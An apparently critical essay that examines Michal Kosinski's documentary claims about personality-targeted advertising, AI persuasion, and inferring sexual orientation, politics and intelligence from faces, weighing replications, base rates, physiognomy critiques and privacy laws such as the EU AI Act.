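The result reported in the news, that matching ads sold about 50% more, comes from the first row. It is based on 390 purchases among more than three million women. Matching made no difference to how many clicked. In the crossword campaign, nearly all the effect came from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the ad meant for the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The puzzle game result is the weakest evidence because the restful ad may simply have been better, although Matz and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation.

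Dean Eckles and colleagues raised a more serious objection. In a proper experiment, people are assigned to ads at random, but Facebook looks for the people in each audience who are most likely to respond to each ad. Among extraverts, it might show the dancing ad to the keenest online shoppers and the quiet ad to others, so the two groups would differ in more than the ad they saw. The groups in the crossword campaign were certainly uneven in size. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching ad and only 8,926 saw the other.

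In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Kosinski and his co-authors agreed that Facebook's algorithms could be a problem for field studies in general, but argued that they were very unlikely to explain these results. The study's design gives some support to this argument, because an ad that is better for everybody, or an audience that buys more of everything, wouldn't create an advantage for matching. The algorithms could still create one if they worked differently for each combination of ad and audience, and nobody outside Facebook can check. The study makes it likely that matching helps a little, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

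### From cosmetics to elections

Voters are harder to persuade than shoppers. The Correspondent cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on people's choices in general elections. The reviewer accused *iHuman* of adding to the hype about AI by making it seem that the technology had caused both Trump's victory and Brexit, and by examining too little whether such models work.

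The criticism of the film is fair, but the reviewer goes too far in writing that there is no evidence that targeting voters this way works. Kalla and Broockman estimated the average effect of campaigning, most of which has nothing to do with personality. Their result still makes it hard to believe that Cambridge Analytica, with its poor scores, decided an election.

Kosinski told a Bloomberg journalist that "candidates win elections" and that nobody knew how much big data had helped. Neither film includes a comment like this. He was less cautious in April 2018, a month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, when he told Andrews that targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". He based that remark on a study of targeted advertisements for cosmetics and games.

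Language models have since removed one obstacle to targeted messaging, the work of writing a different message for each kind of person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychology were more persuasive than general ones, in studies with 1,788 participants. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

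Larger trials have found less benefit from personal information. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* tested political messages that GPT-4 wrote for more than 8,000 people. The messages changed minds, but those tailored to the reader did no better overall than the best general message. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that training and instructions made much more difference than personalisation. AI can clearly persuade people, but so far it does so mainly by arguing well. Using people's traits to influence them, as Kosinski describes, accounts for only a small part of the effect.

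Kosinski also told Andrews that people can defend themselves by becoming aware of how targeting works, which now looks too hopeful. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings about political ads matched to their personality, but the matched ads were still more persuasive than unmatched ones.

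### Abilities nobody designed

Kosinski's recent work returns to his 2018 remark that AI develops on its own. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he gave eleven models stories in which a character believes something untrue, for example because somebody moved an object while the character was away. To predict what the character will do, a reader must separate that belief from the facts. The older models solved none of the 40 tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that the ability was an unintended by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make an earlier model fail. In the published study, a model passed a task only if it also answered several control versions correctly.

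## Reading traits from faces and the claim that privacy is gone

People can stop clicking on Likes more easily than they can hide their faces. In the 2018 film, Kosinski says that his team is training networks to infer "political views, personality, intelligence, sexual orientation" from a picture of a face, according to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. In *iHuman*, he reports that straight men have slightly broader jaws than gay men on average, and that gay women have slightly larger jaws than straight women, according to the transcript published with Piroddi's essay. He adds that the same algorithms could pick out liberals, atheists or members of an opposition, and that atheism is punishable by death in Saudi Arabia.

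### The sexual orientation study

The facial outlines come from *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, which Wang and Kosinski published in 2018. They collected photographs from public profiles on an American dating website, where people state whether they are looking for men or women. After discarding unsuitable pictures, they had 35,326 left, all of white adults, with about equal numbers of gay and straight people.

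Wang and Kosinski then ran the pictures through VGG-Face, a program that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. It turns a face into 4,096 numbers that stay roughly the same from one picture of a person to the next. They followed the method of the Likes study, condensing these to 500, fitting a logistic regression and testing it on people left out of the fitting. For comparison, they showed online workers pairs of photographs, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, and asked which was which.

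The table gives the AUC, the chance of ranking a random gay person above a random straight one.

| | Model, one photograph | Model, five photographs | Human judges, one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Kosinski says in *iHuman* that computers do this much better than people, which is a fair report of the study. But the 0.91 figure that he and Wang usually quote is based on five pictures of each man, more than the human judges were given.

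### What happens among 1,000 men

Half the people in the dating-site sample were gay, a much larger share than in the general population. In *Author Note*, a set of replies to critics that they last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. The model ranks all the men, and someone has to decide how many from the top of the list to flag.

| Men flagged | Gay | Straight (wrongly flagged) | Gay men missed |
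|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 |
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 |

Even with an AUC of 0.91, more than half of the 100 flagged men are straight. The model wrongly flags fewer than 6% of the straight men, but because there are 930 of them, that makes 53 mistakes. With only one photograph of each man, the AUC is 0.81, and about 70 of the top 100 would be straight if the model's scores follow bell curves. The base rate matters just as much. If 30 of the 1,000 men were gay instead of 70, about 79 of the top 100 would be straight even with five photographs.

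According to Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues argued that such a model is therefore not useful for predicting sexual orientation in the general population. That is right for anyone who needs to be sure about individuals. But only seven in 100 randomly chosen men would be gay, and the proportion on the model's list is nearly seven times higher. A government hunting gay men might accept that level of accuracy, which would also endanger the straight men on its list.

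Kosinski and Wang compare the model's accuracy to that of mammograms, which they put at 85%. Mammograms also flag many healthy women, but hospitals can do further tests to find out which of the women flagged have cancer. Police have no such follow-up test for sexual orientation.

### Is the model reading the face or the photograph?

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a 2018 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell of Google and the psychologist Alexander Todorov examined the average faces from the study. The average straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow. Straight men seemed less likely than gay men to wear glasses and more likely to have visible facial hair. Camera angle could matter too, because a picture taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, so holding the phone low could make jaws look different. The critics also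 ran a survey in which eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle distinguished gay women from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the study's model using one photograph.

Kosinski and Wang agree that grooming differs between gay and straight people. They mention baseball caps, which left a shadow on the foreheads in the averaged faces of straight men and lesbians. But they argue that VGG-Face focuses on features that stay the same across pictures, and that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC above 0.7 for men and above 0.6 for women. Neither point settles whether grooming explains the results, because a man who always wears glasses also looks the same across pictures, and a change of camera angle alters the outline.

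John Leuner, then a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested several of these explanations on 20,910 new dating-site photographs from many countries. The method worked again, with an AUC from one photograph of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so this time women were easier to classify. The result hardly changed when Leuner balanced the men so that half of each group had beards, or half wore glasses. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation. Beards, glasses and head angle therefore can't be the whole explanation.

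Leuner then blurred each picture into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. This removed the shape of the jaw and nose, yet the AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. Much of the information must therefore be in colour and brightness, but Leuner could not tell whether it came from make-up, lighting, the type of phone or the skin itself. The outline of the face, which Kosinski shows in *iHuman*, was among the best clues in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's. In Leuner's data, the average gay man did have a slightly narrower jaw, but camera angle could also explain that.

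Kosinski and Wang list one other successful replication, by Dawei Wang in 2022. Its title begins *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, which sounds more like the critics' explanation than Kosinski and Wang's.

Their fallback argument is that the cause makes little difference to privacy, because people choose many of their grooming habits without thinking and few could change all of them. This is a good answer for profile pictures, but a weaker one for the station cameras that Kosinski mentions in *iHuman*. Those cameras would capture make-up and beards, but people don't pose for them or pick the most flattering shot.

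### Politics, personality and intelligence

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used a model to predict political orientation from the profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative, the model told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people in earlier research. Accuracy fell to 69% when Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Head angle alone gave 58% accuracy, because liberals tended to face the camera more directly. Kosinski left out about half of the dating-site users, who had described themselves as centrist, undecided or something else, so real crowds would be harder to sort.

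Rasmussen and colleagues pointed out in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (2023) that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a photograph such predictions depend on. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang did so in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023), and also tried to remove everything except the face. They photographed 591 people at a private American university. The volunteers wore black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved, pulled back their hair and looked at the camera with blank expressions.

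The model's predictions correlated at 0.22 with the volunteers' scores on a liberal–conservative scale, after adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity. That is enough to put two random people in the right order about 57% of the time. The typical error was only about 2% smaller than from guessing the average score for everyone. On official portraits of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13.

The abstract says that human raters did about as well, with a correlation of 0.21. This was the best of 15 results, and it came from averaging 11 raters' guesses about each of 145 faces. Single raters had a correlation of 0.02, which is no better than chance.

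This is the best evidence that faces themselves have some connection with politics. It also suggests that most of the 72% came from other things, although part of the drop is probably because Kosinski and colleagues had far fewer pictures to train on this time. Even here, pose and expression are hard to rule out. The model relied partly on the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, which move with expression. On average, liberals' noses and lips sat slightly lower and their chins were smaller, which is also how a face looks when the head tips forward a little. The researchers told people to hold their chins level, but a small tilt is easy to miss.

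Kosinski says that algorithms judge personality from faces with 64% accuracy and people with 57%. His claim about intelligence, which he makes in both films, is the weakest he makes on screen. His 2021 paper cites research in which people judged intelligence from faces, but none in which an algorithm did. He and his co-authors later listed politics, personality and sexual orientation as the sensitive traits that facial recognition can infer, but left out intelligence.

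Other researchers have looked for a connection between faces and intelligence and mostly failed to find one. Rizhen Qin and colleagues tried to predict measured intelligence from faces in 2016 and reported that it was difficult. In a 2014 study of 80 students, Karel Kleisner and colleagues found that raters' impressions had some connection with men's intelligence but none with women's, and that face shape was connected with neither. Kosinski appears to have published nothing that supports his claim.

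### The charge of physiognomy

Many critics see all this as physiognomy done with computers. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) trace physiognomy from Babylonian omens to Cesare Lombroso, who claimed in the 19th century that he could recognise born criminals by their faces. They connect it with the eugenic laws under which Nazi Germany sterilised more than 400,000 people. *Facing Identity* (2024) places the sexual orientation study in the same tradition. It cites Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson, who call such software "physiognomic AI" and want American local, state and federal governments to ban it.

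Kosinski replies in *iHuman* that a claim isn't false just because people once defended it with bad reasoning. This is logically correct. In their note, he and Wang go further and write that modern science supports the physiognomists' "main claim" that a face displays character to some extent.

The reply doesn't answer Andrews and colleagues' objection. They accept that the models find real patterns but dispute the explanation, because high accuracy doesn't show where a pattern comes from and the researchers haven't ruled out the alternatives. For example, the preprint of the sexual orientation study said that the results gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory, according to which hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. The later note says that the study was never meant to explore that theory, yet it also calls agreement with the theory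 perhaps the most important reason to believe that the model reads faces. Leuner's blurred pictures show that this reasoning is unsafe.

The controlled photographs are a better answer than anything Kosinski says on screen, because they rule out many of the alternative explanations. But they concern politics, and a correlation of 0.22 is far too weak for reading someone's character.

The charge is most serious for his idea of predicting crime, which he compares to a school counsellor looking for children with behavioural problems. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang had already claimed to tell criminals from other people in Chinese identity photographs with almost 90% accuracy. Andrews and colleagues object that "criminal" is a label people apply, so a model trained on it learns the judgements of police and courts.

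Base rates are also a problem for his more appealing idea of using cameras to prevent suicides at stations. Suppose that 10 of a station's 100,000 daily passengers are suicidal, and that the system correctly flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Staff would have to approach about 5,000 people to find the nine.

### Warning people and giving them ideas

Kosinski defends his research by saying that he warns people and invents nothing. "I'm not developing new methods", he says in *iHuman*. This is largely true, since his studies add ordinary regression to other people's software. The statement also describes his studies better than his remark in the 2018 film about training deep learning networks. In their note, he and Wang say that they spent a long time considering whether to publish, and that companies and governments were already using tools meant to reveal traits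 from faces.

They also write that they made sure their work gave no advantage to anyone trying to invade people's privacy. Kosinski's admission in *iHuman* that his warnings may inspire some people is more realistic. Wang and Kosinski put anonymised data and analysis code online. Other researchers can use this material to check the results, but it is of little use to anyone without labelled photographs of their own. The publicity was probably a greater risk than the code. Todorov argued that merely discussing such abilities might encourage repressive governments to try them, even if they don't work.

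Whether a warning justifies that risk depends on what people can do with it, and this one is more useful to lawmakers than to the people it describes. Kosinski and Wang say that Facebook stopped showing Likes publicly by default within weeks of the 2013 study. They treat this as an effect of the study, although the timing is the only evidence they give. Facebook could hide Likes by changing a setting, but no setting hides people's faces. According to the note, people deserve a chance to take "preventive measures", but hiding the revealing features might mean changing one's lifestyle.

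### The "Post-Privacy Age"

Kosinski expects little from lawmakers. Near the end of *iHuman* he says that people should have a right to keep their politics and sexual orientation private, but that technology has made this "essentially impossible". He therefore wants societies to prepare for life without privacy. In their note, he and Wang argue that laws can restrain Google or American intelligence agencies, but that hackers, foreign spies and start-ups with little to lose will ignore them. They conclude that the safety of gay people depends on human rights and tolerance. They add that even if privacy could survive, a world in which losing it did no harm would be better.

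The claim that privacy is gone is partly technical and partly political. The technical part is that software can infer intimate traits from records that people can't avoid leaving. It can infer politics and sexual orientation better than chance, but it makes many mistakes. If software produces a list of gay men and half the names are wrong, a man on the list can still deny that he is gay, so he has lost only some of his privacy. He may lose more of it with more pictures and better software.

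The political claim wouldn't follow even if the software were perfect. Employers can usually see an applicant's ethnic origin, but many countries forbid them to use it. A law can similarly limit who makes inferences from faces and what they may do with the results, even if it can't stop every hacker.

The European Union has taken this approach. In 2022 its highest court ruled that data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation deserves the same protection as data that states it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, which covers much of what Kosinski imagines in *iHuman*.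 Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. These bans remain in force in 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of the Act, but only the rules for high-risk systems.

The Act's list of traits leaves out personality and intelligence, and the Act makes an exception for police who sort lawfully acquired images. It also exempts systems built only for scientific research, so Kosinski could repeat his studies in Europe. It doesn't stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad. The United States has no federal equivalent, although Illinois has required companies since 2008 to get people's consent before collecting their face geometry.

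None of these laws protects an atheist in Saudi Arabia, so Kosinski's pessimism about regulation is justified there. But the tolerant society he proposes instead is no closer there than a privacy law. Until they have one or the other, people in such countries still depend on secrecy, and telling them it is already gone is premature and does little to help them.
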